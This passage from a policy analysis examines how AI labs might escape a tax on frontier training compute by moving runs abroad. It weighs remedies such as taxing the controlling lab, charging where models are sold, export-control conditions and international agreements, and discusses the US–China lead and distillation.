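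Competition gives labs more reason to leave. In the earlier race for an $8 billion prize, two labs pay a 100% tax while a third is outside the government's reach, and each taxed lab expects a profit of about $0.3 billion. If one of them moves abroad, its expected profit rises to $2 billion, and the lab that stays can no longer profit from competing. If the government instead caps the two labs at half their former compute, moving raises a lab's expected profit only from about $1 billion to $1.3 billion.

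### What happened when other activities could move

Nobody seems to have studied how AI labs react to a training tax, because no country has one. The nearest evidence concerns carbon, profits, data centres and chips.

Economists have mostly found no evidence that Europe's carbon market drove factories abroad. In 2019, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan reported no sign that it had shifted European manufacturing's emissions to other countries. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr did find such a shift under the Kyoto Protocol. For countries that accepted its emission limits, the emissions from making goods they imported from countries without limits were about 8% higher as a result. Both results come from years when carbon was cheap and European factories received many of their permits free, so a 100% tax on computing would be a far bigger shock.

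Companies can move profits abroad much more easily than factories, often just by changing which subsidiary owns a patent. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. A training run falls between profits and factories, because the trained model is as easy to send across a border as a patent, but the run itself needs a building full of chips.

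Data centres seem to respond strongly to tax when the alternative sites are similar. A 2019 study by Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the investment by data-centre companies using the state's sales-tax exemption would not have happened there without it. Timothy Bartik's 2018 review of business incentives in general estimated that they change only 2% to 25% of location decisions. Both figures concern choices within one country. Leaving the United States is a bigger step, so the Virginia estimate probably overstates how many labs would move their training abroad.

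The most relevant case is Chinese companies, which lost lawful access to the best American chips in October 2022. Some rented the chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule stopped exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, and new data centres there served customers in China.

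Other Chinese buyers used smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined one estimate based on indictments and press reports of missing shipments with another based on the number of black-market sellers and their volumes. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI guesses is about a quarter but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

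Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If chips make up 60% of the cost of computing, smuggling raises that cost by 30% to 60%. At such prices Lab A would move abroad to escape either tax, but not to escape the ban. An American lab could also legally rent computing power abroad, which should be cheaper than smuggling.

This evidence suggests that companies with a strong enough motive will find foreign chips, and that other countries will build data centres to serve them within a few years. But even with the chips that got around export controls, Chinese companies have far less compute than American labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). An export control can therefore fail in hundreds of thousands of individual cases and still restrict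 frontier training.

### Following the lab instead of the run

A government can remove the tax advantage of moving runs and chips abroad by taxing whoever controls the run, wherever it takes place. An American lab would then owe the same tax on a run in Norway as on one in Texas. To stop labs from avoiding the tax through foreign subsidiaries, officials would have to look at who ultimately owns the company doing the training.

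In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Whether a licence is required depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Data centres must also check whether Chinese companies own the customer directly or indirectly, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule through a spin-off.

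A tax on control could be avoided only if a company's legal seat or its staff moved abroad. The 80% ownership rule makes it hard for an existing company to move, but it wouldn't stop researchers from resigning and founding a new lab in London with foreign investors. Building a frontier lab from nothing takes billions of dollars, so this leakage would be slow, but it would grow if the tax lasted for years.

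### Charging where the model is sold

The government could instead charge any lab that sells to customers in its country, even if the lab and its chips are abroad. The EU's AI Act already applies to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. A tax could work the same way, with a deduction for any training tax the lab had already paid elsewhere.

How well a tax on models trained abroad works depends on the size of the country's market. Suppose Lab A makes half its sales in the taxing country, which charges half the normal tax on models trained abroad. Moving its training abroad would cut Lab A's tax rate from 100% to 50% and gain it $288 million per training run, compared with $693 million if there were no tax on models trained abroad. If the country charged the full tax to any lab that sold there, Lab A would gain nothing by moving unless it gave up its customers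 in that country. The United States could probably insist on the full tax, but labs might stop serving a small country that did so.

A border charge applies the same idea to imports. Since the start of 2026, the EU has charged for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and some other goods. In a 2012 comparison of economic models, Christoph Böhringer and colleagues found that unilateral carbon limits would lose an average of 12% of their effect to rising emissions elsewhere, and that border charges would cut this only to 8%. An AI model doesn't pass through customs, so the government would have to collect the charge from the seller, relying on the seller's own account of a training run abroad. The charge would also miss a lab that trained a model abroad and used it only for its own research.

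### Using the chips as leverage

Foreign data centres depend on chips that the United States can control. Chinese chips cannot yet replace them, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The US government could therefore make chip sales conditional on foreign buyers reporting large training runs or collecting a tax on them.

The November rule shows what such conditions might look like. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide computing above a set threshold to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. If the data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier must assume that it will do so. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold. A rule aimed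 only at frontier training could set a far higher one and affect far fewer companies.

Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But the rule largely exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, as long as the supplier reports the shipments. That exemption makes sense for keeping chips from China, but it would leave a large loophole in a tax on frontier training, because the labs that owe the tax are American.

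The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS now says the restriction on renting has existed since 2023. If a court disagreed, the government might still control shipments of chips but not what foreign owners do with them afterwards.

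Countries that host data centres may also resist. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats work while other countries have no good alternative to American-designed chips, but they also give those countries a reason to develop one.

### An agreement among the hosts

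The United States and China together have about 82% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022, so an agreement between them would cover most of the chips. But any other country could attract labs by staying out of it, and the Gulf states are already offering energy and capital to data-centre developers. This is why the draft international bans rely on a coalition that tracks chips.

An international agreement to tax training could borrow from the global minimum tax on corporate profits, which more than 130 countries accepted in 2021. If a company's subsidiary pays less than 15% in one country, another country may collect the difference, so a tax haven gains little by charging less. But after American pressure, the participants agreed in January 2026 to exempt American multinationals from the main rules for collecting the difference, and a tax on training could be weakened in the same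 way.

Governments haven't got that far with AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. Without verification, each country would suspect the other of letting its labs train in secret.

### Rivals who never pay

Even if no American lab leaves, foreign competitors may go untaxed. ITIF argues that a compute tax would therefore not hinder AI development worldwide and would only send investment and innovation elsewhere. It points out that companies are already looking for data-centre sites in Brazil and Mexico, and that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* also argues that a tax would harm American competitiveness, but the tax it discusses would cover every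 unit of computing, including ordinary business use.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think slowing American labs would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal.

The best figures on this are second-hand. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American labs are about 6.5 months ahead of Chinese labs. With roughly 16 times as much training compute, the American labs should be about 13 months ahead, but distillation lets the Chinese labs close roughly half of that gap.

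If those figures are right, each side of the argument is partly correct. Suppose a 100% tax delays American models by three months. The gap without distillation then shrinks from 13 months to 10. If distillation still halves that gap, the American lead falls from 6.5 months to 5, a loss equal to half the delay. Chinese models also arrive a month and a half later than they would have.

The result depends on how much Chinese labs copy. Anthropic wants the government to disrupt distillation by Chinese labs, which implies that it considers the practice important, though it also has a commercial interest in stopping it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that most Chinese advances come from copying, noting that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Those figures show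 that Chinese labs could make progress without copying, but not how much slower that progress would be.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (Chan 2026). If so, they may not rush to use an opening at the frontier, though individual Chinese companies may have different aims.

Copying helps a lab only while it is behind. On the same figures, a limit that held American labs back by 13 months would erase their lead, after which Chinese labs would have nothing left to copy and no reason to wait for American labs. ITIF's objection is therefore much stronger against a long unilateral freeze than against a constant tax. It is also stronger when the rivals are in countries that can freely buy Nvidia's best chips, because a shortage of computing power is the main constraint on Chinese labs.

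American export policy could quickly ease that shortage. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. If each chip matched an H100, delivering them all would have raised China's end-2025 stock of AI computing power by more than 40%.
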